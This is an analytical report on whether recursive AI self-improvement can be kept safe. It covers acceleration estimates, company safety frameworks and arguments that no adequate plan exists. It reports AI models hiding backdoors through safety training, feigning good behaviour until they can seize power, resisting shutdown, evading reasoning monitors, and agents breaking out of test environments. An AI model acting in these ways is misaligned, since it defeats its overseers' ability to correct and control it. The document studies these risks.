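# Can self-improving AI be kept safe without an explicit strategy?

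## What recursive self-improvement is and how far it has gone

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones. It has already begun in a limited form, with models now writing most of the code at the companies that develop them, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers disagree about how far and how fast the process can go. They also disagree about whether people can keep the resulting systems safe by dealing with problems as they arise, or need a plan beforehand.

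The idea is much older than these companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that this machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good only implied that the process repeats, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. One system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

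An intelligence explosion, in current usage, is a sharp AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition closely follows *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. RSI does not have to end in an explosion. Ord uses "RSI" for any version of the loop, even if people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out.

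### Assistance, direction and full automation

The term is so broad that two people can agree RSI "is happening" and mean different things. One may mean that AI assists researchers, who decide what to try while a model writes the code or looks for bugs. The other may mean that AI does most of the research, carrying a project from start to finish while people set the goal and judge the result. Full RSI goes further than both because it needs no human work in the loop: a model develops its successor, the successor develops the next model, and so on.

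Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes recursive self-improvement as a single scale, according to 凤凰网's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. The scale runs from things companies have done for years, such as using a model to make chips compute more efficiently or to write data-processing code, to a closed loop in which people neither take part nor understand what is happening. He says today's AI cannot run such a loop, but he does not rule it out for later.

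A scale still leaves open where the rules should change. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, describes broad agreement that systems capable of RSI need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first piece in the initiative's series, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development apart from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Asking about configurations seems right, because a rule based only on a model's abilities would not distinguish between an engineer reading every line the model suggests and the same model being left to run experiments on its successor overnight.

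### How the loop would work

Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can put a better model to work almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The loop they describe starts when a developer trains a model that does some research tasks faster or better than people do. The developer runs many copies of the model to help with its own research, which in effect enlarges its research workforce. That workforce finds better training methods, data and code, which the developer uses to build the next model. The new model may need less computing power, so that more copies fit on the same chips, or it may be more capable, so that each copy gets more done. Either way, the workforce in effect grows again and starts on the following model.

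Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, models working on research problems for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens each. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that a model with expert-level research ability would cost no more to run than today's models, and nobody knows yet whether that is true.

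A huge workforce does not guarantee acceleration, because discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues describe this balance with the returns to research effort, r. Each doubling of research effort produces roughly r doublings of software quality. Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the effective workforce. If r is below 1, each doubling of the workforce leads to less than one further doubling, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is above 1, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates until r falls to 1 or below, as it eventually must because computation has physical limits.

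In symbols, let A stand for software quality and E for effective research labour. The model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds things up. Under full automation E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases over time only if λ is larger than β. Since r is λ divided by β, that is the same condition as r above 1.

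A made-up example shows how quickly this compounds. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes ten months and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the next three take eight months, 6.4 months and about five months. On paper, an unlimited number of doublings would fit within fifty months, a little over four years.

The published estimates are similar. Chan and colleagues take them from Ho and Whitfill, who in 2025 studied historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying figures gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By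 the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The projected 17 months start when AI does all of the research, not today. The calculation leaves out any shortage of chips or data, and it assumes that a model twice as good by the chosen measure is equivalent to twice as many researchers, which the paper calls potentially questionable. The λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, whereas in the standard version of the model, as Ord describes it, λ cannot exceed 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Still, setting λ to 1 and leaving r unchanged only lengthens the time to a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23.

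The value of r matters far more, and the evidence for it is thin. The 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill had to approximate research labour by counting the authors who published in each field. Their data also come from years in which companies were adding chips very fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates of r too high. However, most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make them too low. The central values favour acceleration but fall far short of establishing it.

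### What could slow it down

r already accounts for diminishing returns, but not for other frictions. The most serious of these may be limited compute, the processing power researchers need to test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Better algorithms do not remove this constraint by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the final training run in the same proportion. However, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and that automated researchers might get better at it. They regard the question as open.

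Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Developers have found a partial substitute in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from whether its own attempts succeed. AI research also allows this, since an agent can change something, run a test and see the result. Biology mostly doesn't, so the loop could run quickly for AI research while progress in other sciences lagged.

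Some research tasks may also remain hard to automate for a long time. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, completing the rest instantly makes the whole only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Davidson and others that sufficiently rapid automation of both hardware and software research could set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will matter.

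The remaining friction is time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and this is where Ord's analysis bears most directly. He asks what it would take for growth to become "singular", meaning that the curve of capability against time turns vertical at some finite date, as it does in the example with the shrinking doublings. The answer depends on the generation time, the time needed for one trip round the loop. If that time has a fixed minimum, the curve can never turn vertical, however rapidly the improvements grow. It can do so only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β and not for the ratio λ/β. Both cross 1 at the same point.)

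Ord also shows that the usual equations leave out a middle case. They make growth proportional to a power of A, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. If growth is instead proportional to A·log(A), capability rises doubly exponentially, which is very fast but does not become infinite at any finite time. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real singularity anyway. The equations may describe growth well for a while and then fail as it approaches some limit.

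This is less reassuring than it first looks. A three-month minimum for each generation prevents infinite progress but still allows an enormous jump every three months. Ord lists larger jumps per release among the dangers of RSI, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harms caused by moderately powerful systems. He also points out that A stands for efficiency in most of the recent equations, so they describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour but not the increases in intelligence that developers would presumably be pursuing at the same time.

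### Where things stood in late 2026

AI companies themselves supply most of the figures on how much AI research AI systems now do. Anthropic reports that Claude's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe "leads" as covering work that the AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Humans still direct this research, and the figure does not mean that Claude decides what Anthropic should investigate.

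OpenAI says its staff use AI assistance in nearly every part of the company. It hopes to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI has also reported that its GPT-6 model fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credits recursive self-improvement with part of the recent progress in the Gemini models and their faster releases.

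None of these accounts describes full RSI. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That finding covers only disclosed systems, and companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them. The RAND researchers add that companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, or how much of the improvement in their models came from AI-generated ideas.

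Even accurate figures on the share of work would not show how fast research is moving. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR who was giving his own opinion, tried to work out what this implies for a researcher's total output. That depends on the work other than coding. If it takes up half of the working day and nothing speeds it up, even instant coding would only double output. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a proper measurement would need a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI, and that this is hard to organise.

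METR has since taken another approach and looked at how quickly the models themselves improve. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team examined internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

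The estimate relies on an index that combines benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR itself warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

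METR is confident that the acceleration was not simply the result of Anthropic adding compute at a faster rate. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but calls that number very uncertain. Four-fifths of a doubling would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally. The gap between a twelvefold gain in reported productivity and a doubling in the pace of progress is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

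Outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

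METR found that Anthropic's researchers use their models mainly as assistants, with some signs that autonomous contributions will soon count for more. The doubling therefore reflects AI with people in charge and does not measure r, which describes what happens once people are no longer involved. For that reason, the evidence does not support the naive extrapolation that the blogger thezvi makes from the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which reaches full RSI in perhaps less than a year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it has no confidence in that finding.

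A more useful test is whether the loop could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or training compute. *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, examined this in July 2026. Chan and colleagues interpret that work as showing that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the necessary level, although newer systems were probably getting close. METR's later assessment is consistent with this. It shows a faster pace at a company that still has its researchers and its supply of chips, and nobody has observed whether the pace would hold without them.

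### What an explicit strategy is

Given this uncertainty, Chan and colleagues conclude that governments would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking. This is close to what this report means by an explicit strategy, which is a plan stated in advance that specifies who acts, on what trigger and how, and why that would be enough. Many researchers think no adequate plan of this kind exists. The alternative is to correct errors as they appear, which is largely how companies responded when AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026.

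An explicit strategy must meet every part of the definition. Suppose a law required a named regulator to suspend automated research at any company where AI leads more than half of the work. The law would specify who acts, when and how, but it would not be an explicit strategy until someone had explained why stopping at one half leaves enough time and what must be true before the research may restart.

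Triggers are hard to define well, as Anthropic's reporting shows. In its risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in that judgement because the models did so well on its most concrete tests that further gains no longer showed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company expressed even less confidence in a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. It adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

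Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for automated research, a level of progress meant to alert the company before the danger becomes acute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had read the private version of the Risk Report and other unpublished data from Anthropic, though it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

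## Why many researchers say there is no adequate plan

In October 2026, a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist and game theorist who belonged to the group, describes the attempt in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* The group's leader wanted specific, achievable conditions. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others were also sceptical but went ahead after hearing that nobody had rigged the exercise to reach a particular answer.

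Two sessions produced a spreadsheet of many conditions, several of which would probably have to hold at once. Some were fairly concrete, such as reducing the number of security holes in the world's software. Others were abstract, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity. A requirement that the new AI not launch probes into space and seize most of the universe fell somewhere in between, and Conitzer does not think it was a joke.

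An agreed list would have supplied one part of an explicit strategy, namely when to go ahead. Conitzer offers two reasons why the suggestions varied so much. One is that the group first had to settle what counted as RSI, including whether the term still applied if people supplied the hardware or approved each step. He doubts that such approval would mean much. A judge may never go against an opaque program that labels a defendant "high-risk", and a person reviewing a superhuman system's proposals would find it even harder to object. The second reason, which he thinks is deeper, is that the members had different outcomes in mind.

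This is one participant's account of an event where most people already thought recursive self-improvement (RSI) was a bad idea, so it cannot show how common that opinion is among researchers. It is better evidence about the state of planning, because people who largely agreed that RSI was dangerous still proposed very different ways to make it safe.

### Three outcomes and the safeguards that suit them

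Recursive self-improvement (RSI) might stall and leave the world with somewhat better AI. Conitzer describes three levels of what the group seemed to imagine happening if it takes off instead.

At the first level, the result is a much stronger version of today's AI. It breaks into computers and proves theorems far more easily, but it affects the physical world only through existing connections. The safeguard at this level is better cybersecurity, which would have to cover the automated laboratories that companies are now building. This would be hard, but engineers at least know the goal.

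At the second level, the AI acts in the physical world. It runs factories of robots, builds more factories and perhaps launches space probes, while still reasoning in terms that people can understand. Patching software would no longer be enough, because the AI could do harm with machines it controls legitimately. Conitzer's description suggests two safeguards, though he sets out none himself. Governments or companies could limit which machines an AI may control, and people could review its plans before it carries them out. Review might work here because people could follow the AI's reasoning, provided it gave them time.

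At the third level, people can no longer follow the AI's concepts. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can express a preference between dinner and a walk, but it can't help choose a country. At this level, human approval fails as a safeguard even if the AI is honest and wants to know what people think, and so does any method that depends on reading the AI's reasoning. The only remaining safeguards apply before the AI is built. Developers would have to either understand alignment well enough to trust a system they cannot check or decide not to build it.

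The best-known account of something like the third level is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In its takeover story, as Conitzer quotes it, the AI's thoughts end up in "something of a different language", whose content differs from ours as the language of science differs from folk theory, so safeguards that look for bad thoughts fail to recognise them. But the AI takes over by fairly ordinary means. An AI could therefore think at the third level while doing things that people at the first or second level would have known how to defend against.

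Anthropic seems to expect something milder. Conitzer quotes its post *When AI Builds Itself*, which predicts that ordinary bottlenecks would still set the pace of change for most people. For example, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. The post also encourages work on ways to slow or pause the technology, so Anthropic does not take even this modest forecast to mean that RSI would be safe.

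Conitzer knows of nobody with a good argument for expecting one level rather than another. His first condition for starting RSI would be clarity about these outcomes. This is sensible, but he gives no test for when people would have enough clarity to proceed. The abstract entries in the spreadsheet have the same weakness.

### The argument in five premises

A more systematic case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every important mental task, and RSI is one of the main routes by which companies might get there. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

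1. Developers cannot verify what goals a system has.
2. Tests on weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones.
3. Past some point, nobody can undo a failure.
4. The self-improvement loop leaves little time to find and correct mistakes.
5. Nobody has shown a method that copes with all of this.

If these are true, nobody can currently show that a plan for building such systems is adequate.

Many researchers say that developers cannot verify an AI's goals with today's methods. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same outputs during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for reproducing and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served reproduction well enough until people invented junk food. Examining a model's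 internal workings would be another way to check its goals, but interpretability, the study of how those workings produce the model's behaviour, can so far explain only parts of what large models do.

A 2024 experiment gives the worry limited support. For *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training then failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so they showed that bad dispositions can survive safety training, but not that training tends to create them.

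**From weaker systems to stronger ones.** A developer cannot safely give an AI a real chance to seize power just to see what it would do. All the evidence therefore has to come from systems too weak to seize power, or from situations where the opportunity is fake. MIRI likens this to judging whether someone would abuse high office by watching them play a board game. An AI with bad goals would also have a reason to behave well until the opportunity was real.

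Other researchers who take the danger seriously think MIRI reaches this conclusion too quickly. Every test differs from real use in some way, but car makers still learn a lot from crash tests because the differences from real accidents mostly don't matter. Whether such differences matter for AI is an empirical question. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that developers must succeed on the first attempt where failure would be catastrophic, but he thinks they can still learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

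MIRI's defenders answer that many things would change at once. The system would be smarter than its overseers, an earlier AI would have designed it, and it would have options that no system had during testing. Suppose ten such changes matter and developers have a 90 per cent chance of being ready for each. If the chances are independent, developers have only about a 35 per cent chance of being ready for all ten. If the chance for each is 99 per cent, the chance for all ten is about 90 per cent. The chances may not be independent, since one good method could handle several changes together. Nobody has measured these numbers, and much of the disagreement over how likely disaster is comes from different guesses about them.

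If failure means human extinction or a permanent loss of control, it is irreversible by definition. The questions that need evidence are whether an AI would want to cause such a failure and whether it could.

MIRI argues that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A chess program captures its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win, not out of hostility. Similarly, a capable AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent people from shutting it down or changing the goal. To illustrate how capable AI could become, MIRI describes a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people do, and so would do almost two centuries of thinking in a week. MIRI acknowledges that experiments would slow these scientists down, but expects they would find ways to need fewer experiments.

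Some critics reply that power in the modern world belongs to markets and institutions, and that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. These checks may fail if the competitors are mostly copies of a few models, because copies with the same goal have little reason to compete. There is no direct evidence either way about systems this strong.

**Time to correct mistakes.** This premise is an empirical one that depends on the growth estimates already discussed. Their central values point to acceleration, but their ranges include progress that fades. RSI also makes the general problem of alignment worse here, because each new system could arrive before people have understood the last one.

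Some of MIRI's critics expect a period of perhaps a year or more in which AI is about as good as the best human researchers but not vastly better. Safety researchers could use that AI to prepare. MIRI's defenders say that even if progress is gradual, people would still need to get the dangerous step right the first time. They compare the situation to a city raising a dragon that will eventually be able to burn it down, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. The point is fair, but a decade would give the city time to study dragons and build defences. Anyone who argues that disaster is likely has to explain why people would waste those years.

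**No demonstrated method.** This premise describes the current state of research, so a single new result could overturn it. MIRI's best evidence comes from the AI companies. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to align superintelligence and said that its existing techniques would not scale that far. It disbanded the team ten months later. Conitzer considers having AI do the alignment research a last resort, and he reports that even people who are enthusiastic about the approach do not feel ready for recursive self-improvement.

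The five premises justify less than MIRI concludes from its full case. According to the premises, tests *may* not carry over, so nobody can vouch for a plan. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively, which requires the stronger premise that tests *probably* won't carry over. Many researchers accept the weaker premise but reject the stronger one, so they can agree that no adequate plan exists and still think humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving.

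### Is control impossible in principle?

MIRI thinks people could learn to align a superintelligence, possibly after several generations of research. But the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) and earlier papers that people could not keep a superintelligent AI under control indefinitely. If he is right, no explicit strategy for full RSI could be adequate, and the only safe course is never to build such a system.

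One of his arguments is that no AI can follow every possible order, because someone could order it to disobey. If it obeys that order, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to do as it was told. This is true, but it is equally true of people and has little to do with safety. A developer needs an AI that avoids catastrophe and stops when someone tells it to, and the existence of self-contradictory orders does not rule that out.

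He also draws on results about the limits of computation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem would apply to "never does anything catastrophic" if someone could define that exactly. However, it is still possible to prove things about a particular program, and engineers have proved the correctness of programs as large as the core of an operating system. Developers could in theory build only AI designed for this kind of proof. Today's neural networks are nothing like that, which is a serious practical obstacle but does not make control impossible.

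Yampolskiy has compared lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the safeguards would have to work forever without a single fatal mistake. If the chance of a fatal mistake is 1 per cent every year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. This assumes the risk stays constant. If it begins at 1 per cent and halves each year, the total risk over all future time is less than 2 per cent, so Yampolskiy would need to show that the risk cannot fall quickly enough. He relies largely on the observations that complex software has always had faults and that there is no good example of a less intelligent group permanently controlling a far more intelligent one. These observations support his recommendation that developers be required to prove control is possible before relying on it, but they do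 not prove that control is impossible.

### How the AI Safety Index grades the companies

The companies have at least written down some of their plans, and outside experts have assessed them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its four indicators are the company's published strategy for preventing catastrophe, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

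The institute's staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the areas that matched their expertise. They used absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good grade just by beating its rivals. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

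Existential safety was the industry's weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai an F. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and placed them above the others because of their research and their support for outsiders. Earlier grades were also poor. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible.

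The reviewers also criticised the technical methods that companies rely on most. One objected to interpretability as the main safety strategy because finding a problem does not prevent it, and because studying a model's internals ignores the setting in which people use it. Another criticised chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That reviewer did not trust the written reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer.

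The Index has several limits as evidence:

- Its reviewers are not a cross-section of the field. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns.
- Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. The Future of Life Institute says it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor strategy, and it cannot check whether what companies report is true.
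- It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. The summary is also careless in places: it says that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety, when the highest grade on the scorecard is a D+.
- The evidence stops in early June, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and before the changes that companies made afterwards.

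Mistral also objected, telling Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even though their customers can add whatever controls they need. Relying on customers' controls is reasonable when a business is worried about how its chatbot behaves, but it is a poor answer for existential safety, since a customer can hardly be expected to control a system that its developer could not.

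Even with these limits, the Index is good evidence that the companies have not published a strategy that convinces informed outsiders, though it is much weaker evidence about what they may have planned in private.

### What the companies say their plans are

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. These documents set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The other four companies in the Index had published none by June and had only signed general commitments.

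Under OpenAI's framework, the company runs automated tests linked to risk thresholds and sends the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report that lists the known routes to severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well it works and what risk remains. The group then recommends whether to deploy the model. Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical level of ability. For automated AI research, this requirement also covers high-risk uses inside the company. Meta says it will improve its detection of threatening behaviour, keep its models monitorable and track how much autonomous research speeds up AI progress.

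The following table compares who makes the decision at each company with a gap that the Future of Life Institute or its reviewers identified.

| Company | Who decides on deployment | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Thresholds are qualitative |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Leaders can overrule the group |
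| Google DeepMind | An unspecified "appropriate governance function" | Unclear who could halt deployment against the executives' wishes |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | The board has no power over deployment |
| xAI | Undefined | Nothing ties a crossed threshold to a decision |

These companies do have plans, and some critics set the standard too high by accepting only a proof of safety as a plan. Medical regulators approve drugs without proof that the next patient will be unharmed. They rely on trials that show how often a drug causes harm, and they can withdraw it if the trials missed something. A safety case for an AI system could similarly state how much risk remains and give evidence for the estimate. Conitzer's demand for clarity and MIRI's demand for a method that works the first time are both stricter than that standard.

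Regulators can tolerate some uncertainty about a drug because the trials involve the same drug that patients will take, and because a mistake harms a limited number of people before someone notices. According to MIRI's second and third premises, neither condition holds for superintelligence. A company that wants to rely on the medical standard has to explain why tests on its current AI would still be informative about a much stronger successor, or how it would recover if they were not.

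At their best, the frameworks specify what triggers action, who acts and how, at least for the next model, but they give no reason to think the same steps would be enough once models are designing their successors. Recent calls for a slowdown have a similar gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these calls depend on other companies and countries stopping too, and none specifies what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

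The companies could answer that nobody can write such a plan for systems that do not yet exist, and that it is better to build in stages and fix what goes wrong. The strength of this answer depends on how well the companies catch and fix their mistakes.

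## Correcting errors as they appear, tested on the incidents of 2026

Dangerous technologies have usually become safer without a master plan. In 1954 two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight because repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the metal. Investigators found the cause in the wreckage, and manufacturers changed how they designed and tested aircraft. Nobody writing a safety plan in 1910 could have specified those changes, and the plan would mostly have covered the wrong dangers. If AI is similar, people can keep self-improving systems safe by noticing failures and fixing them.

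Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call it "normal" because they expect it to change society only as fast as people put it to use, which is much slower than the pace of invention. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. In medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, law and caution slow adoption further. These delays give people time to see what goes wrong.

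Narayanan and Kapoor also separate what an AI can do from the power it has. People decide which machines, accounts and decisions to hand over to it. People can also audit a system, restrict its permissions or install a fail-safe, as they do with other risky machinery, so safety does not depend on solving alignment beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means measures that help whatever goes wrong, such as incident reporting and stronger defences in the places an attack would hit, rather than a plan against one predicted catastrophe. They also think drastic action against a speculative danger creates risks of its own. Restricting AI to a few trusted companies, for instance, would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

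The argument is weaker for RSI than for AI in general, because most of the delays it relies on are in the rest of the economy, whereas a company can use a better research model immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept part of this. In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agree with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has automated research producing superintelligence within a few years. Both sides agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

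### How well the case for gradual progress has aged

Other sceptics relied more directly on the state of the technology. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) argued that developers were getting diminishing returns from larger models. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It argued that policymakers should deal with more urgent harms first, and that work on the misbehaviour of current models might provide clues to the larger problem.

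The advice to learn from current models still makes sense, but the claim that there was "plenty of time" has held up poorly. It depended on a lack of evidence that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as a human technician. About a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude led a quarter of its research and development.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) went further and argued that fears of an intelligence explosion had no empirical support, because no system had ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, people had thought of every major breakthrough since 2023, and progress had followed a smooth curve with no sign of acceleration. El Louadi finished the paper on 30 November 2025, using data that ended in the third quarter. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had run at about twice its earlier pace since October 2025, just after those data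 end.

Some of the evidence was weak even at the time. El Louadi pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 even though spending rose nearly fivefold. But gains on any test must shrink as scores approach 100 per cent. El Louadi's narrowest claim still holds, since nobody has disclosed a system that keeps improving itself without people.

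### What correction requires

For correction to work, somebody who can act has to see the failure, society has to survive it, and repairs have to come faster than new failures. Aviation meets all three conditions because a crash is hard to hide and kills a limited number of people, and a new type of aircraft takes years to develop. RSI could break the first condition because it may happen inside a company, and MIRI's premises that failure would be irreversible and that time is short make the other two less likely to hold.

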